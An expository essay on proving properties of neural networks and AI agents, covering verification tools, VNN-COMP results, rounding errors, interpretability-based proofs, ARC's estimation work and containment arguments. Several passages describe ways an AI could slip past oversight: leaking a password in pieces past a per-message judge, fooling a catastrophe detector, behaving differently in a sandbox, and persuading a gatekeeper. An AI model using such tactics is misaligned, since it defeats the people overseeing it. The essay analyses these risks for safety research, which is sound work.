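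The same applies to data from strangers, which can turn out to be a program. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* describes how attackers built a small computer out of the JBIG2 image format's compression operations and combined it with a memory error to break into dissidents' devices. The software was supposed to display pictures, and its developers had no reason to expect that they would have to prove anything about programs hidden inside them.

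## Bounding what a neural network can output

A feed-forward neural network takes a list of numbers and passes it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. The most common choice is ReLU, which turns a negative total into 0 and leaves other totals unchanged, so a total of z becomes max(0, z). Training chooses the weights. After that, every pass through the network takes the same number of additions and multiplications, so it always stops. (A language model makes a new pass for every fragment of text it writes, and may go on writing indefinitely.)

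The halting problem therefore doesn't prevent us from proving what a single pass can output, but the number of possible inputs makes it difficult. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. Suppose we want to know whether raising or lowering any or all of these numbers by 1 can change a network's label for one image. There are up to 3³⁰⁷² such images, about 10¹⁴⁶⁶. Checking every one would be a proof, but there are far too many to check.

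### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
output = h1 + h2
```

The cheapest way to limit its output is to pass intervals through it instead of numbers:

1. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2.
2. So h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2.
3. So the output lies between 0 and 4.

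This proves that the output is at most 4, using about as much computation as two runs of the network. But the output never comes close to 4. h1 can be 2 only if x2 is 1, and h2 can be 2 only if x2 is −1. The intervals don't account for both neurons depending on the same x2.

To get the exact limit, we can split the inputs into four cases, depending on whether each neuron is on (its total is above 0) or off. Within each case the network only adds and subtracts:

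| h1 | h2 | Output | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 × x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The output is therefore at most 2. No lower limit would be true, because the inputs 1 and 0 give exactly 2.

If the specification requires an output of at most 3, the network meets it, but a tool that uses only intervals has to return "don't know". Case splitting proves it but takes more computation, since a network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases. The maximum is four for this network and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for one with 300 neurons.

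Modern tools usually start with a method between the two, which uses straight lines as limits. When z is between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never more than 1 + z/2. So h1 is at most 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, and h2 is at most 1 + (x1 − x2)/2. Adding these limits cancels x2 and leaves 2 + x1, which is at most 3. The straight-line limits prove "at most 3" without any splitting because they keep track of the inputs that h1 and h2 share. They can't prove "at most 2.5", which is also true.

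Branch and bound splits only where such limits are too loose. To prove "at most 2.5", we can first split on h1. If h1 is off, the output is just h2, which is at most 2, so that case is settled. If h1 is on, the lines still only give an upper limit of 3, so we split this case again on h2 and get at most 2 both times. This leaves three cases to check instead of four. In a large network, one good limit can settle a case that would otherwise split into billions more.

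Sampling would also have suggested the right answer, but it would not have proved it, because it leaves other inputs untested. If we run the network on 1,000 random inputs, about 26 outputs will be above 1.9, the largest will be around 1.996 and none will exceed 2. Suppose we add a third neuron, h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.99), and change the output to h1 + h2 + 1000 × h3. When both inputs are 1, the output is 12. The new neuron is on for only one random input in 80,000, so 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss it and still suggest a limit of 2. Intervals give a limit of 14, which is higher than necessary but holds for every input.

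### Complete verifiers and the networks they can handle

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input that violates it. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an influential complete verifier. It extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU neurons, and split them into cases only when necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that compute which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some did not finish.

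Branch and bound with linear limits has since overtaken this approach. Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a contest, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results. Each tool received a network, a specification and a time limit, which was 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong result lost 150.

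The main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses graphics chips to compute linear limits, which it combines with branch and bound. A deliberately simple tool that used linear limits without splitting produced only 544 proofs. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 questions. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

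The winner's 94% success rate may not hold for other questions about networks, because the people who propose benchmarks pick questions to suit the contest and often leave out the very easy ones. One of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, also ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With 1,000 seconds for each question, the tool reached no result on 2,994. One classifier labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the label was correct and would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range.

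The smallest networks in the contest have about 100 parameters (weights and other numbers fixed by training), and the largest has 138 million. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network classifies photographs, and the contest included only 18 questions about it, some of which let only one pixel vary. One benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary.

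Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to bound because they multiply varying quantities together and use more complicated functions than ReLU. The contest's benchmark for them has two image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. The classifiers label about 60% of their images correctly. The benchmark's designers replaced one of the usual operations, layer normalisation, with a simpler one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same two transformers for the previous year.

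Another benchmark tests whether a network with about 4,000 parameters reliably recognises when a chatbot user asks something like whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that step. The proof shows that the small network gives the right label for every point in a box around some reworded sentences, but another rewording could land outside the box.

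Some researchers try to prove things about a transformer's internal workings instead of its output. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which gives each piece of the input a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for proving statements about these weights for all inputs near a given one, for instance that the same few pieces always receive the most weight. Checking only one input could not rule out that a slightly different input would give the most weight to other pieces.

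Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 results from one tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 94 from another and one from α,β-CROWN. A tool called SobolBox reported 204 times that a property held after searching through sampled outputs, a method its developer acknowledges is unsound. The contest doesn't yet require tools to write out their proofs for a separate checker, but the organisers want to require this in the long term.

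### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Katz and colleagues also proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verification here means deciding whether any input in a given range makes the network violate its specification. Running the network once can confirm that a given input does so, but finding such an input is, in general, at least as hard as 3-SAT. That is the problem of assigning true or false to each variable in a list of clauses, such as "a or not b or c", so that at least one part of every clause is true.

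A VNN-COMP benchmark by Edoardo Manino shows how to turn such a formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A separate neuron can then test each clause. The neuron for "a or not b or c" could compute max(0, b − a − c), which is 1 if a and c are 0 and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two more neurons for each variable detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The network can produce a certain output only if the formula can be true, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would solve 3-SAT quickly.

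NP-completeness alone doesn't establish how slow the best verifier must be. For a lower bound, researchers rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows at least like 2^(cv), where v is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above 0. Manino's formulas have at most five clauses per variable, so the networks have at most 7v hidden neurons. If the hypothesis is true, a complete verifier needs time exponential in the number of neurons on some networks.

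In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof that Lean has checked. Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in the new running time grows more slowly than the number of variables. The hypothesis therefore no longer supports the claim that verifying a network must take exponential time. The result also removes the reason mentioned earlier for expecting no strong counterexample to the black-box hypothesis.

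The NP-completeness result still stands because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Whether P equals NP is still unknown, and a verifier that was efficient on every ReLU network would show that they are equal.

The refutation doesn't immediately give us a better verifier either. To use a 3-SAT algorithm on a network, we would have to write all the network's arithmetic as a logical formula, with variables for the binary digits of every intermediate result. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons but about 13,000 parameters, so the formula could easily have millions of variables. A running time slightly below exponential in millions of variables could be far longer than trying all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of neurons being on or off. The results on both sides also concern the worst possible networks. To learn how hard a particular trained network is to verify, people mostly try it, as they do at VNN-COMP.

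### When the computer rounds the numbers

Many proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Consider this network, with one input between 0 and 1:

```
h1 = max(0, x + 16777216)
h2 = max(0, x)
output = h1 - h2 - 16777216
```

In exact arithmetic, x cancels out and the output is always 0, so we can prove that it is never negative. Most networks, however, run on floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. The 32-bit kind keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can represent only even numbers. When x is 1, the computer rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216, then subtracts 1 and 16,777,216 to get −1. The proof is correct for exact arithmetic, but it doesn't apply to the floating-point program that ran.

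The order of the steps also affects the output. If the computer first adds h2 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts the result from h1, it makes the same rounding error twice, so the errors cancel and the output is 0. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, but these errors matter when an output is very close to the limit in the specification. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can search for such cases. They found images that a network misclassified even though a complete verifier had certified that it would classify them correctly.

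The VNN-COMP organisers faced this problem when judging counterexamples. To allow for rounding, they used to accept inputs that slightly violated the specification's input constraints. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance changes the question, so that one tool could correctly prove a property while another "correctly" refuted it. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that proved the property. These rules make the judging repeatable, but they don't establish what the network would output on other hardware.

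One remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up at each step of the computation, so that the interval also contains the rounded result. PyRAT's developers say that their verifier accounts for floating-point errors in this sense when it runs on an ordinary processor. A wide margin between the computed limit and the specification also helps. If exact arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2 and the specification allows 3, the rounding errors would have to add up to more than 1 to matter, and it is often easy to prove that they don't.

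### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Intervals, lines and case splitting work the same way on every network, whatever it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding how a particular network works can shorten a proof about it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

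Researchers trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They wanted to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy, the share of all possible inputs for which it gives the right answer. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can run the network on all of them. A record of those runs proves the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the 151 networks.

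Attention in these networks gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so 12 gets nearly 12 times the weight of 10. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually dominates.

The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. It lets the proof consider only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 5, 12, 40, 7, these simpler versions include 5, 5, 40, 7 and 12, 12, 40, 7. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network returns 40 on all the simpler versions, it also returns 40 on the original. A second shortcut groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst about the group, since those numbers should receive little attention.

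| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Much smaller numbers grouped together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. All three results are true lower limits on the accuracy of the same networks. Some of the 102 methods tried gave short but almost useless proofs, which established an accuracy of only about 0.0003%.

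The shorter proofs are weaker because they have to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. For example, attention in these networks depends almost entirely, but not completely, on the size of each number. The proofs were stronger for networks that followed the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. A proof's strength can therefore test how well somebody has understood the network.

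Small unexplained errors can also build up. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and one simple component captures nearly all of it. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing. The same problem gave a limit of 4 for the two-neuron network, but here it compounds over many more steps. The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, which would make compact proofs hard to find for deep networks.

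Another difficulty is that people had to work out a separate proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of a few recurring features. In principle, the same method produces a proof for any network with a crosscoder. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the errors were too large to prove anything useful about the whole model, though the limits for some individual layers were informative.

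Much of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows that training can reduce this overlap. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10% of a layer's performance with an ordinary crosscoder and about 60% with one trained to avoid overlaps. Less overlap makes the features easier to reason about, but this isn't a proof about a language model.

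### Estimating an average without running the network

Gross and colleagues suggested that estimating what the unexplained parts of a network typically do, instead of assuming the worst, might avoid the build-up of errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, is pursuing this idea and wants to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input.

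We can try this on the two-neuron network. Suppose we choose x1 and x2 at random between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely:

1. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1/3, so x1 + x2 has mean 0 and variance 2/3.
2. If x1 + x2 followed a bell curve with this mean and variance, the average of h1 would be √(2/3)/√(2π), or about 0.326.
3. The same goes for h2, so the estimated average output is 0.651.

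The exact average is 2/3, or 0.667. The estimate is slightly off because x1 + x2 doesn't follow a bell curve. We can improve it with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The rest are 0 for a bell curve, so they measure how much a distribution differs from one. For x1 + x2, the third cumulant is 0 and the fourth is −4/15. If we correct for the fourth, the estimate becomes 0.668. Sampling would typically need about 300,000 runs to get that close.

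*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to much larger networks. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a feed-forward network in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer.) The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order for all the neurons in a layer, including those describing how neurons vary together. The cumulants of the weighted sums follow an exact rule, but for ReLU the algorithm uses an approximation built from polynomials and drops the smaller terms. It carries the cumulants from layer to layer and returns the mean at the end.

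The researchers tested the algorithm on networks with 256 neurons in each layer and random weights, as before training. They compared its estimates with averages over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. With four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling needed for the same accuracy. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a May 2026 summary of the work, adds that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has yet optimised it for hardware.

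The advantage was greatest for rare events. In one test, the network's last step checked whether a value was above 3, and the algorithm estimated how often this happened. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, whereas 5,700 samples would usually include no such event.

An estimate of this kind is neither a simulation, because the algorithm never carries out the network's steps on an input, nor a proof. Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomials in place of ReLU, the algorithm's squared error is small on average over random weights. At high accuracy, it achieves this in less time than sampling, by a factor equal to the network's width. But the theorem doesn't limit the error for a particular network. The 0.651 above likewise came from the network's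 weights by definite rules, and it was still wrong. We know how wrong it was only because we could calculate the exact answer.

Even an exact average is not a limit on what a network can output. If a network outputs something dangerous on one input in a trillion, its average may look excellent, but a verifier should still report that input as a counterexample. Such rare inputs matter because someone who wants to misuse the system won't choose inputs at random.

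### The matching sampling principle

ARC hopes to go much further than random networks. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the ultimate aim as estimating the probability that an AI system does something catastrophic when such events are too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent things to go wrong, each with probability one in a million. Observing one would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Somebody who understood this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

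The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that understanding a network never has to be less useful than sampling it. For every type of network, it says, there is an estimator that works for every setting of the weights, provided that it also receives a suitable explanation of how the network works. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights, and people need not be able to understand it. For any desired accuracy ε, the estimator has to meet three conditions:

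- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is no larger than one would expect from averaging 1/ε² random runs.
- It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the average from the network's structure and doesn't generalise from examples.

So far, nothing prevents the explanation from containing the answer itself. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, c and x. For a randomly chosen c, the estimator has to estimate the average output over all x, and its error only has to be small on average over c. A short explanation can't list all the answers because c has far too many possible values.

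The third condition has no formal definition, but ARC gives an example. Suppose a network takes n binary digits as input, and a rough argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. An ordinary sampler would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, counting 1 for each of those 100 inputs and 0 for the rest, because it has found no structural reason for the others to be similar. If the output is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimator could return 1 once it had that explanation.

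ARC's main argument is that large patterns don't occur by chance. Suppose a circuit with 100 binary inputs outputs 1 on 49% of them, when a rough calculation predicts 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a gap of that size would be extremely unlikely unless something in the circuit caused it. Two parts of the circuit might use the same input and so tend to agree, and the explanation can include this. Or only ten of the inputs might matter, so the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove that a short explanation exists in every case.

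Nobody today can estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. Wu and colleagues note that, if the conjecture is true, someone could do this by reasoning about the rules and the strategies each network uses.

The conjecture is also hard to test, because two people could disagree about whether a method counts as mechanistic. And an explanation that exists may be impossible to find. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, in which an algorithm tracks the network's training and builds up the explanation in about the time the training takes. David Matolcsi's 2025 series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, discusses how hard it is to find explanations and to use them to estimate small probabilities.

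ARC itself acknowledges several problems. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires a program that recognises catastrophes, and a sufficiently capable AI system might fool it. The estimator also needs an exact description of the inputs, which exists for board games or random numbers but not for what people will type into a chatbot. Wu and colleagues list handling inputs known only through examples as an open problem.

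The biggest gap is between random networks and trained ones. The algorithm works on random networks because their neurons' values almost follow bell curves, so a few cumulants capture most of the deviation from those curves. ARC expects training to create patterns that only particular high-order cumulants reveal, and there are far too many high-order cumulants to track. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the network stopped being random as it learned.

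By late 2025 ARC also had methods that compete with sampling on some related problems, such as estimating how likely a random logical formula is to be true. For trained networks, ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which patterns to track and updating it after every training step. One version of this idea treats the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but ARC doesn't think it works quite as stated. For example, the network might begin by scrambling its weights with a one-way function, and a simple description of the weights would then give little information about what the network does with the result.

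## Deciding whether an agent that runs code can be verified

A single pass through a language model always stops, but an AI agent makes many passes. A surrounding program feeds the model's output back to it, lets it save notes in files and runs programs the model writes. Some writers conclude that nobody can ever prove such an agent safe. To judge that conclusion, we first need to know which parts of an agent can compute without limit.

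### Where unbounded computation enters

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and in one pass the input goes through each of them once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that this keeps a single pass within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can count. Following a long series of links is probably outside this class. For example, given a map of one-way streets, a transformer probably can't determine in one pass whether it is possible to drive from A to B, if it has to be right for maps of every size. ("Probably" because the proof assumes that certain classes of problems are different, as most researchers believe.)

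A model can do more if it writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each new token, or fragment of text, becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text serves as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing about t tokens. If the number of tokens may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way. With no limit on the chain of thought, transformers can imitate any Turing machine, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

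These proofs rely on assumptions that deployed models don't meet. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each token can attend to all earlier ones, however many there are, and that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. They also simplify attention, so that it weights some tokens equally and ignores the rest, and they change the normalisation step. The construction in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) requires a limit on the number of steps to be fixed in advance, and a higher limit requires more layers. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision and the number of parameters fixed, but the model's context window, the text it can read at once, has to grow with the memory the task requires.

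Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, object that such results describe a family of models, with a larger model for each larger problem. Nobody can deploy a whole family. They make the same objection to a 2025 result by Qiu and colleagues on the Turing completeness of prompting, which also lets the window and the precision grow. For a single model with a fixed window, they found that the computing power depends mainly on the software that chooses what the model reads next:

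| What the software does | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary of fixed length | No more than a machine with a fixed number of states |
| Keeps the text in a queue and adds one token per step | Whatever a Turing machine can with a tape about as long as the input |
| Keeps the text in a queue and adds up to two tokens per step | Whatever any Turing machine can |
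| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Whatever any Turing machine can |
| Runs Python programs | Whatever any Turing machine can, whichever model it uses |

A system that relies on summaries can't check whether two very long texts are identical, because it has compressed the first into a few tokens by the time it reaches the second. In the queue systems, the model reads the front of the queue, and the software removes the first token and adds the model's output at the back. The queue never gets longer than the input if the software adds only one token each time, but it can grow without limit if the software adds two. Schuurmans and colleagues proved in 2024 that this is enough for Turing completeness. Schuurmans had claimed in 2023 that external memory is enough too. Cui and colleagues note that this earlier work tested whether a real model could carry out each kind of step,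 but didn't prove how a transformer would do it.

A system that can run Python is Turing-complete even if its model only copies the user's program into the tool. The debate over idealised transformers is therefore irrelevant to verifying any agent that runs code.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, also distinguish the model from the agent. They proved that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. The sum 1 + 1 + … + 1 has a different answer for each number of ones, but in a long enough text, the rounded numbers that mark each token's position start to repeat, and small attention weights round down to 0. They also proved that, for any Turing machine, an agent built from such transformers, a memory and a few simple tools can carry out one step of the machine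 per cycle. They then tested real models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. GLM4.5-air got 73% right when it answered in one go, and 83% as an agent that did one operation at a time. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent was ahead by 35 percentage points.

### What a finite context changes

Suppose a model has no tools, knows 100,000 different tokens, reads only the last 1,000 and always writes the most likely next one. The window of 1,000 tokens then determines the next token, and there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible windows. As with any computer with finite memory, a procedure could therefore determine whether the model ever stops, or ever writes a certain word, by running it until it stops or a window repeats.

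This makes the questions decidable in principle, but nobody could check every case. A million computers, each testing a billion windows per second since the beginning of the universe, would have tested about 4 × 10³² of them. A proof covering all the windows would have to come from reasoning about the weights, and the methods for doing that don't yet work on large language models.

Tools make verification harder. If the agent can save files, the context window is no longer the system's whole state, and the same window can recur with different files on the disk. If the agent can read web pages, a repeated window needn't lead to the same next step, because the page may have changed.

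### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

The best-known argument against verifying advanced AI comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version in 2021, which received wide press coverage. They suppose that somebody has written a program `harm(R, D)`, which always determines correctly whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D. They then consider this program:

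```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I
    do the harmful act
```

1. T is a Turing machine, which only writes on its own tape, so running it harms nobody.
2. `halt_harm` therefore harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise never gets as far as the harmful act.
3. By asking `harm` about `halt_harm`, we could find out whether any machine T stops on any input I.
4. No program can do that, so `harm` can't exist.

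To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program on any input and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that containing it is impossible.

The four steps are correct, but the conclusion depends on how they define containment. Their guard must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise. A guard that refuses to run `halt_harm` for every T and I would never let the harmful act through, but it would sometimes block a harmless run, in which T would never have halted. The theorem rules out a guard that makes neither kind of mistake, but not one that is always safe and sometimes too strict.

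Alfonseca and colleagues write that a guard would have to simulate the program in isolation. This claim is false, because a guard can also reason from the program's text, but their proof doesn't need it. They add that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language. But people have verified the seL4 kernel, which is written in C. To show how hard the problem is, they also mention about 40 five-state Turing machines for which nobody had been able to determine whether they halt. Blanchard and colleagues have since settled the question for every five-state machine.

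Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI systems uncontainable, acknowledges that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". This is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The response compares the theorem with the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. People can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, engineers want to verify particular programs, which they can design to make verification easy, as Omohundro also argued.

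CSER also disputed the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. It argued that even an AI that surpassed people at every task they ordinarily face could be built not to run them, because those tasks aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons.

### Agents that run the code they write

CSER's first point holds for today's agents as well as it did in 2021. Developers mostly haven't made the choice described in the second. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run programs, usually in general-purpose languages, and much of their usefulness comes from this.

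A proof has to cover every program an agent might run, even though the agent chooses its programs for a purpose and nearly all of them probably stop. The agent also reads text from strangers, such as web pages, which can contain instructions meant to make it run an attacker's program. The attacker may well choose that program because it is hard to analyse.

Suppose an agent will run any Python program that a user gives it, with access to the user's files. The agent could delete a file, because a user can give it a program that does so, and we don't need a theorem to show this. The halting theorem matters when we ask whether a particular program will delete a file. The useful proofs for such an agent are therefore about the programs, or about whatever controls their access to the files.

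A time limit helps with part of the problem. If the software stops every program after ten minutes, running `halt_harm` for ten minutes in an isolated copy of the system shows whether it reaches the harmful act. However, this test takes as long as the program itself, and the program may behave differently in the copy if it can tell that it is in one or if it depends on messages from outside.

### Building in a stop

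Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building systems that are certain to stop and putting a filter on their output:

```
filtered(i):
    o = model(i)
    if judge(i, o) is "yes":
        return o
    return a reply that the judge accepts for i
```

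Here `judge` is a program that determines whether a reply o is acceptable for an input i. The proof that `filtered` returns only acceptable replies is short. `filtered` returns either a reply that the judge has just accepted or one chosen because the judge accepts it. The proof works for any model, however complicated, as long as the model and the judge both stop and an acceptable reply always exists.

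Melo and colleagues go further and infer that if a system always stops, its other properties become decidable. This is true if the input has a fixed length of L bits, because a computer could try all 2ᴸ inputs, but not if the program accepts inputs of any length, as the `watch` example showed. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of cases to something like 2⁸⁰, but at a nanosecond per case, one computer would take 38 million years to check them all.

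They also point out that the guarantee can disappear when somebody runs the model in a loop as an agent. The loop may never end, and the judge has only assessed one reply at a time. An agent could send a quarter of a password in each of four messages, and a judge that checks each message separately might accept all four. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. This prevents an endless loop, but the judge would still need to remember the earlier messages to catch the password.

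### Properties that depend on how a program works

Rice's theorem concerns only what a program returns for each input. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that many things people want from AI also depend on how it works. For example, two programs might return the same harmless answer, but only one of them writes a secret on its tape and erases it first. Anyone who can watch that program's tape learns the secret. Speed can matter too, because a self-driving bus must choose how to avoid a collision while there is still time to act.

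Fox proved that Rice's theorem can't settle whether such properties are decidable, and concluded that the question is still open for containment, contrary to Alfonseca and colleagues. The proof is correct, but a property that Rice's theorem doesn't cover may still be undecidable for another reason. We can adapt `halt_harm` to Fox's own example:

```
leak(n):
    run T on I
    write the secret on the tape, then erase it
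    return 0
```

If running T doesn't itself write the secret, `leak` reveals it exactly when T stops on I. So no procedure can determine for every program whether it leaks the secret in this way. Alfonseca and colleagues didn't need Rice's theorem for their main result either.

Fox also mentions role-playing experiments in which a person posing as an AI talked a "gatekeeper" into releasing it, and treats them as a reason to expect containment to be undecidable. The experiments are evidence about how easily people can be persuaded, which is a separate question from whether containment is decidable.

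It is decidable whether a Turing machine always stops within a fixed deadline, such as a million steps, because it can read at most a million squares in that time, which leaves finitely many cases to check. If the deadline may grow with the length of the input, the question is undecidable in general. On an input of length n, a program could simulate another Turing machine T for n steps, then run past its deadline if T has stopped. Deciding whether this program always meets its deadline would require deciding whether T ever stops, which is undecidable in general.

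### Systems that rewrite themselves

An AI system that has been proved safe may later change its own program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to this situation. If an update rule turns each program into a new one and makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some technical conditions no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the update will preserve its safety status.

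Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify lasting safety unless the system eventually stops changing what it does, so that only narrow AI could be certified safe for good. This doesn't follow, as a small example shows. Call a program safe if it stops on every whole number from 0 upwards and always returns an even number. The update rule is:

```
update(f):
    return the program that takes n and returns
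        f(n) + 2 * n, plus 1 if f(0) is 2
```

A program that always returns 2 is safe, but its updated version returns 2n + 3, which is odd. The rule therefore meets the conditions of the theorem, and no procedure can predict its effect on every program. If we start with `double`, successive versions return 2n, 4n, 6n, 8n and so on. But "the program always stops, returns an even number and returns 0 when given 0" is an invariant. It holds for `double`, and if it holds for f, it also holds for the updated version of f. Every future version is therefore safe, even though no two behave alike.

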